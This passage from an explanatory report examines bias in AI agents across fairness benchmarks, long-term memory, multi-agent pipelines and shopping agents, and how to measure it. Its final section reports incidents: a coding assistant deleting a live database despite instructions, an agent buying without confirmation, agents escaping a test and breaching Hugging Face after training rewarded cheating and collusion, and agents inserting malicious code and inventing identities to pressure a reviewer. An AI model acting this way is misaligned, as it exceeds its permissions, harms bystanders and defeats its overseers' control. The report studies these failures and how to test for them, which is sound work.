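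To check that their software could find a disparity, Morla and colleagues programmed a mock model to deduct 25 points from Black women's names. The benchmark detected the penalty, but the penalty was about ten times the size of the differences they found in real models, so the check gives little assurance that the benchmark can detect small effects.

Each test was a single call with no working tools, so the benchmark also could not detect an agent that searches harder for problems in one group's records. The profiles are invented, one practitioner reviewed each domain, and three of the four models come from one company. The paper is a preprint, and the results it lists for its public leaderboard, including the researchers' own, are self-reported.

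For a confirmatory study, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repeats. About 50 profiles with two repeats would have similar power, but the third repeat gives a better estimate of the noise floor, which can't be estimated at all from one run per input. The study should use new profiles, and more names per group to separate group effects from the effects of individual names. Researchers should also state in advance which group they expect to come last.

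With six groups, the recommended design takes 648 calls for each combination of model, domain and instructions. At the price the researchers give for Haiku, that would cost less than $1.50. Detecting a penalty half as large would take about four times as many profiles, or roughly 144. Testing an agent that makes 20 model calls per run would cost at least 20 times as much, and would take more runs if the agent's longer trajectories made its scores noisier.

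## Bias carried through memory, pipelines and groups of agents

An audit of single calls cannot show what happens to a disparity over a whole run. Later steps might amplify it, dilute it, or leave it the same size but make it harder to find.

This example extends the earlier loan application from four checks to five. Each check passes 95% of applicants from group X and 90% of equally strong applicants from group Y.

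| Checks so far | X still in | Y still in | Ratio of Y to X | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0.947 | 5 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 81.0% | 0.898 | 9 points |
| 3 | 85.7% | 72.9% | 0.850 | 13 points |
| 4 | 81.5% | 65.6% | 0.806 | 16 points |
| 5 | 77.4% | 59.0% | 0.763 | 18 points |

Each check has a ratio of 0.947, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the combined ratio falls below 0.8 at the fifth check. A lender who audited each check separately would find that each one passes.

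The calculation assumes that an application has to pass every check, that nobody who fails gets a second chance, and that the pass rates stay at 95% and 90% among the applicants who remain. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If all five checks rejected the same people, the first would remove them and the other four would reject nobody, so the ratio would stay at 0.947. A real agent's ratio is probably between 0.947 and the calculated one, because its checks share one model but look at different facts.

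Whether the disparity grows also depends on how the lender measures it. Y applicants are twice as likely as X applicants to fail the first check, but 1.8 times as likely to fail at least one of the five. The extra checks therefore slightly reduce the disparity in relative failure rates, but widen the gap in approval rates from 5 percentage points to 18.

All the evidence about real models comes from simulations. Some use real people's records, but none involve an agent making decisions about actual customers or patients.

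### How a stored opinion affects later decisions

An agent with long-term memory saves past exchanges outside the model. Software then retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new task and adds them to the model's input. Suppose a loan officer asks the agent about a repayment schedule and complains in passing that seasonal workers never plan ahead. The agent saves the exchange, and weeks later a fruit picker applies for a loan. The software retrieves the complaint because it concerns seasonal work, and the model processes it alongside the applicant's income and debts. An audit of the same model with an empty memory would miss any bias the complaint introduces.

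Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated this process with six models over 100 exchanges. The simulated user asked ordinary exam questions, and another model added a prejudiced aside to up to 30% of them without changing the question itself. For example, the user might mention an older colleague who was baffled by a new tool that a younger one mastered immediately.

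The researchers tested three memory systems. Mem0 retrieves past exchanges similar in meaning to the current one, LangMem groups past exchanges into clusters, and Letta moves information in and out of the model's context window, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

Every 20 exchanges, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on 3,776 decision scenarios covering nine characteristics, including race, age, religion and income. For example, the agent might have to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, the salaries of job candidates who differed only in race. The agent could read its memory during these tests, but the researchers did not save its answers there.

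They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1's averages in the race scenarios were 56.2 for Asian, 51.5 for white, 42.3 for Hispanic and 39.0 for Black candidates, a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The table shows how much the standard deviation, averaged over the nine characteristics, had grown after 80 exchanges with the highest rate of prejudiced messages. The last two columns show the growth when a second model checked the memories.

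| Agent and memory system | No protection | Llama 3.2 3B checks | DeepSeek-V3.1 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

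Judging from the group averages in the paper, DeepSeek's average spread started at about 7.2 points, so it grew by nearly 80% with Mem0 and about 24% with Letta. The choice of memory system can therefore greatly affect the spread, even with the same model and conversations.

Ma and colleagues report that closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little, while open models were more susceptible. But with LangMem, the spread for Claude Haiku 3, a closed model, grew slightly more than DeepSeek's. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, resisted the prejudiced messages well, perhaps because it uses context less. A lender would gain little from that kind of resistance, because it needs the agent to use its memory.

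Prejudice about one characteristic often affected decisions about others. When the researchers inserted only one type of prejudice, the spread grew in 70% of the pairings between that type and an unrelated characteristic, compared with about half expected by chance. For example, stories that blamed poor people for being unreliable often went with larger penalties for racial minorities in hiring. But prejudice against older workers tended to reduce other biases. The researchers suggest that these stories made the agent focus on efficiency and pay less attention to characteristics such as religion, but did not test this.

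A fixed instruction to ignore biased history had little effect. With LangMem, it reduced the growth from 2.31 to 2.21 points for DeepSeek and from 2.43 to 2.06 for Claude. The instruction often made the model overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also widens the spread.

Tagging worked better. A separate model with no memory of its own reads the retrieved exchanges and attaches a warning to any that look biased, naming the type of bias and whom it favours. With DeepSeek as the checker, this roughly halved the growth, but the spread still increased in every case. With Llama as the checker, it made little difference and sometimes did harm, so the checker must be able to recognise the prejudice.

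The figures have two weaknesses. They show the change since the start of each run, without subtracting any change that would have happened without prejudiced messages. The spread also doesn't show the direction of the bias, so it can grow whether the agent turns against the group in the stories or comes to favour it.

The experiment also left out the most worrying way for bias to build up, in which one unfair decision becomes a precedent for the next, because the researchers did not save the agent's decisions. A loan agent that consults its own past cases might reject one seasonal worker by chance and then treat that rejection as a reason to reject others, which would turn run-to-run variation into a lasting bias.

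### Groups that are more biased than their members

A lender might ask several models to discuss each application, hoping they will correct each other. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested such discussions in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, using groups of three drawn from ten models by five companies. Twelve groups predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

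The groups used two forms of debate. In the first, each agent read the other agents' answers and reasons before giving its own. In the second, each agent drafted an answer alone and revised it after reading the others' drafts. A debate ended when all three agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, which rarely happened, the last agent's answer became the decision.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the groups that predicted income.

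| Members | Each member alone | Shared discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

All three groups included GPT-4.1, yet the groups' gaps ranged from 7.7 to 13.6 points. The first group's gap was larger than any of its three members' own gaps, so copying the most biased member or averaging the three members cannot explain it.

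This can happen even without a discussion. Suppose three agents are each wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 10 points. If they are wrong about different men but the same women, a majority vote corrects every mistake about men and none about women, so the group's gap is 20 points. The group's gap depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap, which a lender cannot learn from each member's error rates. Comparing the debates with a simple vote among the same models would show how much the debates themselves contributed.

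The first group's result is also uncertain, because its gap in the shared discussion was only 1.8 points larger than its most biased member's, and a few changed predictions among the 488 people could account for that difference. The paper's tables give no margins of error. Because the study compared unmatched men and women, the gaps may also partly reflect that incomes were harder to predict for one sex.

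Across all the groups, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. The median change was a fall of 3% for the income data and 8% for the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap rose by at least 38% and 45% respectively. Another measure was the share of actual high earners or high-risk customers that a system identified. The median gap between men and women on this measure fell by 80%, a much larger improvement than the modest one the paper describes.

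Madigan and colleagues also report that groups amplified bias by up to a factor of ten in extreme cases. This figure compares a group with one member at a time, so it can be large just because that member had very little bias. When Grok 4 predicted that someone was a high earner, the chance that it was right differed by only 2.3 points between men and women. One of its groups had a gap of 25.6 points, about 11 times as large, but another member of that group, Claude Sonnet 4, had a gap of 27.7 points on its own. A lender who had chosen Grok 4 for its small gap would lose that advantage by using the group instead, even though the group was no worse than its most biased member.

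Agents may also adopt stereotypes from each other. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had four agents discuss multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "unknown" and whose other options relied on stereotypes. The number of stereotyped answers more than doubled in some discussions and more than tripled in the worst case. Stereotypes spread mostly in the first round. With five agents, discussions were generally less biased when each agent could see fewer of the others' answers.

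Nguyen and colleagues conclude that groups are usually more biased than single agents, but part of the difference may come from how they count bias. They count a conversation as free of stereotypes only if all four final answers are, so a group has four chances to give a stereotyped answer and a single agent has one. This resembles the earlier mistake of comparing a gap across six groups with a difference between two runs.

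In one set of questions, a single GPT-4.1 mini agent avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time. Four agents that never spoke to each other would all do so 55.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 86.4% of the time if their mistakes were identical. Groups that cooperated scored 84.3% and groups that debated scored 77.6%. Both scores fall within that range, so neither shows that talking did harm. Groups whose agents had conflicting social identities and competed with each other scored 26.7%, which is too far below the range for the agents' individual mistakes to explain. However, few lenders would design such a group, and answering a test question differs from deciding who gets a loan.

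### When every agent in a pipeline has the same bias

Agents in a pipeline do different jobs and pass their work on. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course, and gave some of the agents a hidden instruction to favour women, or in other tests men, in borderline cases.

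The longest pipeline worked as follows:

1. One agent summarised patterns in the data.
2. A second agent used the summary to predict whether a student would fail.
3. A conventional statistical model made its own prediction.
4. If the two predictions agreed, the statistical model's prediction stood. If they disagreed, a third agent acted as judge.

The researchers measured the effect of the instruction by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for the favoured group to the rise for the other group. If the rate fell from 30% to 20% for women and rose from 30% to 35% for men, the effect would be 15 percentage points. The table shows the effects of an instruction to favour women among 395 mathematics students. The third column is the sum of the results from three separate tests, each with the instruction given to only one agent in the pipeline.

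| Model | One agent, no pipeline | Pipeline, sum of separate effects | Pipeline, all three agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 29.6 | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that pipelines amplify bias, with the joint effect of several biased agents exceeding the sum of their separate effects, and say the pattern is similar across models. Their figures clearly support this only for Gemini 3. The difference for GPT-5.4 was within the margin of error, and for the other three models the joint effect was smaller than the sum. Even with Gemini 3, the pipeline with three biased agents was no worse than one biased agent working alone.

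The evidence is stronger that the pipeline diluted the bias of a single agent. Adding the statistical model and the judge to a shorter pipeline reduced the effect of a biased prediction agent by an average of 74%. The design helps explain why this protection could fail with Gemini 3. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge, but a neutral judge can overrule it. A biased judge has little influence if few cases reach it. When both are biased, more cases reach a judge that favours the same group as the prediction agent.

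If a lender uses one model for every role, the same bias may affect each one. A statistical model trained on past loans might not share that bias, but it could have learned others from the lender's earlier decisions.

### An audit stage that cannot keep up

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a hospital with too few beds. Each patient was paired with another who was clinically identical but differed in one detail, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. In one version, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, decided whether to allocate a bed and audited its own decision. In the other, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions.

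Patients in a pair had different outcomes 6.9% of the time with the single agent and 6.1% with the pipeline. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.2, so the pipeline might have reduced unequal outcomes by 40% or increased them by almost a fifth.

Arslan attributes every unequal outcome to the demographic detail, but there are other possible causes. GPT-4o-mini might give different answers about two identical patients, or one patient might take a bed that is then unavailable to the other. Testing pairs with no demographic difference would have shown how often outcomes differ for these reasons alone. Without that baseline, the study is better evidence about how well auditors find unequal outcomes than about how often agents discriminate.

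The auditors could review every decision in half of the pipeline runs, and only one per time step in the other half. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper, and the last column comes from a follow-up experiment that put the riskiest decisions first.

| | No limit | One review per step | One per step, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | 38 | 32 | 24 |
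| Reviewed | 38 | 21 | 22 |
| Flagged | 31 | 18 | 19 |
| Missed | 7 (18%) | 14 (44%) | 5 (21%) |

The overloaded auditors flagged 18 of the 21 unequal outcomes they reviewed (86%), compared with 82% when there was no limit. Most of the extra misses were cases that nobody reviewed. A hospital that checked only the quality of completed audits would see no decline, even though the share of unequal outcomes that were missed had more than doubled.

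For the follow-up, the auditors first reviewed decisions that denied a bed or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. This raised the share of unequal outcomes they reviewed from 66% to 92%. The share they flagged also rose, but there were so few cases that the increase could be chance. The method depends on biased decisions involving a denial or a mention of a protected characteristic. If a loan agent approved an applicant at an unfairly high interest rate and cited a short credit history, auditors would review that decision last.

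Splitting the decision may still have made problems easier to find than with one agent. When the single agent audited itself, it flagged fewer than 1% of its decisions under each of five rules on matters such as discrimination and invented facts. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. But some of those flags may have been false alarms, and the 49 flagged cases in the main experiment still ended in unequal outcomes.

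The study is a single preprint that tested one older model. Its main conclusion about capacity is still plausible, because auditors cannot flag a decision they never review.

### Why AgentFairBench found no amplification

Morla and colleagues expected disparities to grow as their instructions became more elaborate, but found no steady rise in any domain. The one clear jump was in Llama's lending decisions, where the gap rose from 0.88 times the noise floor when the model imagined a debate to 2.40 times when it could request information. They advise cautious readers to discount this result and one other. They also acknowledge that the benchmark is not powerful enough to rule out amplification.

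Bias could not accumulate from one step to the next in AgentFairBench, because each decision was a single call with no memory or working tools. When a model requested more information, it had to decide without receiving any. In hiring, Haiku made such requests in 10 of 60 calls with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's names. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if an agent could act on its requests, an extra one might delay an application or bring in a document that changes the decision.

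The studies also differed in where the bias came from. Ma and colleagues inserted prejudiced messages and Wu and colleagues inserted biased instructions, so later steps had a strong bias to pass on. AgentFairBench relied on the models' existing biases, which were so small that even if the weakest significant one had doubled, its main ratio would probably not have shown the change.

To find out whether a real loan agent amplifies a disparity, a lender could test each check separately on fresh files and then run the same files through the whole process. If each check has a ratio of 0.947 but the whole process has a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.763, the checks probably reject some of the same people, or a later step corrects part of the disparity. If the ratio for the whole process is below 0.763, something passed between the steps is making the disparity worse.

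## Shopping agents that favour positions, brands and AI-written text

Agents can be biased about products as well as demographic groups. If a shopping agent tends to buy whatever appears in the top row of a web page, its user may pay too much, and sellers further down the page lose sales however good their products are. The user is unlikely to notice, because each purchase looks reasonable on its own.

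Researchers test whether agents favour certain positions by building mock shops and setting each product feature at random. In a real shop, the products at the top of the page are often also popular or well reviewed, so purchase records can't show which of these features the agent responded to. Randomising the features removes any connection between position and price or rating, so any link between position and purchases must come from the agent's response to position. Unlike most demographic audits, these experiments change several details at once.

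Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight categories of product, such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, in which they shuffled the positions, altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. An agent saw a screenshot and had to choose a good product for a typical person. The researchers could analyse between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

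### A small choice model

The researchers estimated the effect of each feature with a conditional logit model, which economists often use for choices among several options. Each product has a utility U, the sum of the effects of its features, and a weight of e^U. The chance that the agent chooses a product is

chance = the product's weight / total weight of all products on the page

If eight products are identical, each has a 12.5% chance of being chosen. For GPT-4.1, adding the "Overall Pick" label to one of them raises its utility by about 0.8, which multiplies its weight by e^0.8, or 2.23. The other seven each keep a weight of 1, so the labelled product's chance rises to 2.23 / (2.23 + 7), or 24%.

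The same model can be used to convert the label's value into a price increase. For GPT-4.1, multiplying a product's price by λ multiplies its weight by about λ^−1.6. The price increase cancels the label's effect when λ = e^(0.8/1.6), or about 1.65. A seller could therefore charge about 65% more with the label and sell as often as without it.

### What moved the three agents

The table shows the price increase that each advantage would offset.

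| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row offset roughly a doubling of its price. The largest figures are extrapolations, because about two thirds of the altered prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original. A "Sponsored" label made the agents less likely to choose a product, and a seller would have to cut the price by 8% to 14% to make up for it. An advertisement could still pay for itself if it moved the product to the top row.

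All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns, so a seller could not secure the best position for all three at once. The estimates imply that if the eight products were identical, the most likely choice would be the top left corner for GPT-4.1 (37%), the second place in the top row for Claude (27%) and the third for Gemini (20%).

Allouah and colleagues also found strong position effects when agents received a plain text list, so these preferences do not come only from how the models process images. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. Telling them to prioritise price as well made all three at least three times as sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained.

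The mock shop was simpler than a real one. Agents could not open a product's page, and the user stated no preferences. An agent given a detailed request might rely less on position.

### Accepting the first offer

Some shopping agents will negotiate with sellers instead of reading a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive.

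One test for position bias used three identical businesses and varied their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. Every model chose the first proposal at least 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages are consistent with 9 and 2 choices out of 15, so the sample may have been too small to estimate such ratios precisely.

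An agent that accepts the first offer costs its user nothing if all the offers are identical, but when it pays immediately it cannot know whether a better one is coming. Suppose each business charges a random price between $10 and $20. The first offer will average $15 and the lowest of three will average $12.50, so accepting the first makes sense only if waiting for the other two would cost the user more than $2.50.

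In another experiment, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they wanted, minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals, though other explanations are possible. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so accepting early offers may do little harm if all the businesses are suitable.

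### Preferring text that a model wrote

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer items that a model has described. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each original advertisement to a list of facts, and five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote new advertisements from that list. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

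The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Items | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap was widest for products, where people usually preferred the human-written version. The comparison with people is preliminary because it relied on 13 research assistants, six for each type of item.

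Showing each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either author, but it can hide a preference. A model that always took the first option would choose AI text exactly half the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that position decided about 40% of items in a typical test. The results also varied between runs. In three runs of one test, GPT-3.5 chose films with GPT-4's summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

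Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, then tested whether models favour their own writing in particular. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's appeal to all the models and each model's general preference for AI text, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis would have detected a five-point preference 97% of the time, so any preference for their own text is probably small, although the evidence for films alone is weaker. A seller who uses GPT-4 to write an advertisement would therefore gain with all five models, not only GPT-4.

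This shared preference could disadvantage people who write their own text. Xu, Li and Jiang point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that job applicants increasingly use language models to refine their résumés, while employers use the models to make hiring decisions.

### Brands, tools and suppliers

Agents may also favour particular brands, but this is harder to establish. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The researchers did not swap brand names between products, so Claude may have been responding to the watch's features.

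In an informal 2026 survey by the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code when asked for a coding agent, and OpenAI's tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. In 28 of 161 product categories, one product was the dominant choice across all the leading models surveyed. A survey like this can reveal suspicious patterns, but to show that the brand caused them, a tester would have to swap the names on otherwise identical product descriptions.

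Agents make similar choices among their own tools. A loan agent might have access to two services that return the same credit record, and its choice would determine which company gets paid. *BiasBusters* (2025) groups tools that do the same job, so differences in quality cannot explain an uneven split. It measures the unevenness as total variation, the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even. If an agent chooses three equivalent services 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the total variation is about 0.37, or 37% of its choices. The tools' names, descriptions and order in the list can all affect the choice.

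### Newer models and audits that expire

Recent studies disagree about how much position still matters. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five language models with records of human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it reduced people's. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used little reasoning effort.

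*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that changing the position of options altered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points in two sets of tests. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little position bias when choosing independently, less than people did. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly preferred options that came first. It measures each influence on an agent by the price increase it offsets. The studies used different models and tasks, so a result from one shop may not apply to another.

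A result may not apply to the next version of the same model. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products. Their estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, the top row would get 48% of purchases from the preview version and 64% from its replacement. The researchers call this an inversion, but the preview version had almost no preference between the rows, so the update mostly created a preference rather than reversing one. The office lamp and toilet paper that the agent chose most often also changed, and one Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share.

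This unpredictability differs from run-to-run variation. Each version's preference between rows was steady enough to estimate precisely from thousands of choices, but more runs of the old version would not have revealed the new version's preference. Preferences can also shift without a new version. When the researchers repeated their August tests in late September, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly. An audit that names the model but not the date could therefore be misleading within two months.

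### Sensible shortcut or bias

Some of these preferences may be reasonable. Shops often put relevant products near the top, and a platform that awards an "Overall Pick" label may have sales and returns data that the agent cannot see. The researchers assigned positions and labels at random, but the agents could not know this. Relying on such a cue is a bias if the agent gives it more weight than the information it carries justifies.

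A tester could tell the agent that the order is random. If the agent had been using position as a sensible shortcut for judging quality, its preference for certain positions should then disappear. In the closest existing test, agents were instructed to ignore position, which did little to change their choices. The three models also favoured different columns, which is hard to defend as a shortcut because useful information about quality should have drawn them to similar places. Their shared preference for the top row is easier to justify.

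Researchers also test whether agents miss a clearly better option. Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 29% of the time. Popularity is often a useful cue, but it can also lead agents away from the right product. In shopping tests with a correct answer, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* found that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points in every model tested.

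The preference for AI-written text needs a different test, because both descriptions in each pair referred to the same item. The buyer was no worse off with either choice, though a human writer could lose the sale. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, argues that the models may have responded to style or better writing, not to AI authorship itself. He suggests adding text by expert human writers to the comparison. If models still preferred the AI text when independent readers judged the two equally good, quality would be a poor explanation. To find out whether polished writing is a useful sign of a good product, a tester would also need to check whether sellers who use it deliver better products.

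A cue that helps shopping agents choose well can become less useful once sellers learn to exploit it. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only the product's real features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad's new title raised the product's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same title raised its share by about five points with Claude Sonnet 4 and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini gain could have been due to chance.

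## What deployed agents have shown

Reports of real-world failures undercount bias because it is hard to see in a single case. Somebody usually notices when an agent deletes a company's database, but a shopping agent's preference for the top row of a page shows up only when someone compares many purchases.

Suppose a loan agent approves 70% of applicants from group X and 65% of equally strong applicants from group Y. One Y applicant's rejection is very weak evidence of bias, because the agent also rejects 30% of X applicants. An investigator would need about 1,400 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, the lender could attribute it to differences in income or debt, because real applicants aren't matched on these factors.

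Some kinds of unpredictability are just as hard to see. If an agent decides borderline applications at random, each applicant sees only one decision and never learns that a second run might have produced the opposite one. Incident reports mostly cover severe failures that nobody foresaw, and rarely cover run-to-run variation. They also tend to leave out successes, so a news story about a deleted database does not show how many databases the agent handled safely.

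### Two failures in ordinary use

Rabanser and colleagues mention two well-known cases from 2025. One is the incident described earlier, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A developer could have tested for this by giving the agent a disposable database and the same prohibition, then counting violations over many runs. Some test tasks would need to make breaking the rule look useful, since an agent with no reason to touch the database would probably leave it alone.

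The incident does not show whether the agent would make the same deletion every time it reached that point in the work or only once in a thousand times. Replaying the session from a saved copy would show which, and a developer would want to know that before choosing a repair.

The other case involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for its user. The user expected it to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it made a purchase without authorisation. Trial purchases in a mock shop could have revealed the problem if it was common. But if Operator skipped the confirmation once in 500 purchases, 100 trials would have had an 82% chance of missing the problem.

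Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, and calculate it as follows:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. The overall reliability score excludes this score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

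The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of tasks. A lender would much prefer the second agent if the severe violation meant deleting every customer's records. The researchers also measure severity on its own, which would distinguish the two agents.

### Tests that reached real systems

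In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test that OpenAI had expected to keep them isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, puts the number of agents at roughly 700. It also summarises the technical reports on the incident, which found that training had inadvertently rewarded the models for cheating and for communicating with one another. OpenAI took about ten days to connect its models to the breach.

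Testing one agent at a time would not have shown how hundreds would work together. Examining what the training rewarded might have given an earlier warning.

Anthropic's case later that month had a simpler cause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's security evaluations. Anthropic meant to test the models in a closed environment, but a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet, which someone could have discovered without running an agent.

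Experts disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the agents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that models from several developers took routes nobody had authorised, even though the developers had strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

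Mitchell's argument explains why the agents attacked anything at all, and Hobbhahn's concerns which targets they chose. An agent can be expected to attack a practice network when asked to, but this doesn't show how willing it is to attack a bystander. A test of that willingness has to count how often the agent goes beyond its task.

### Ten runs out of 122

Most incident reports do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. An exception is the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute was testing agents built on seven models with security challenges on two simulated networks. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that developers use to block misuse.

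In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI gives enough detail to calculate a rate for the two models involved. The intervals below assume that the runs were independent.

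| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on the mix of models and does not describe any one of them. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 26 runs would have included unsanctioned actions at that model's observed rate, instead of 10. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would be even more misleading, because most of the actions were part of a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

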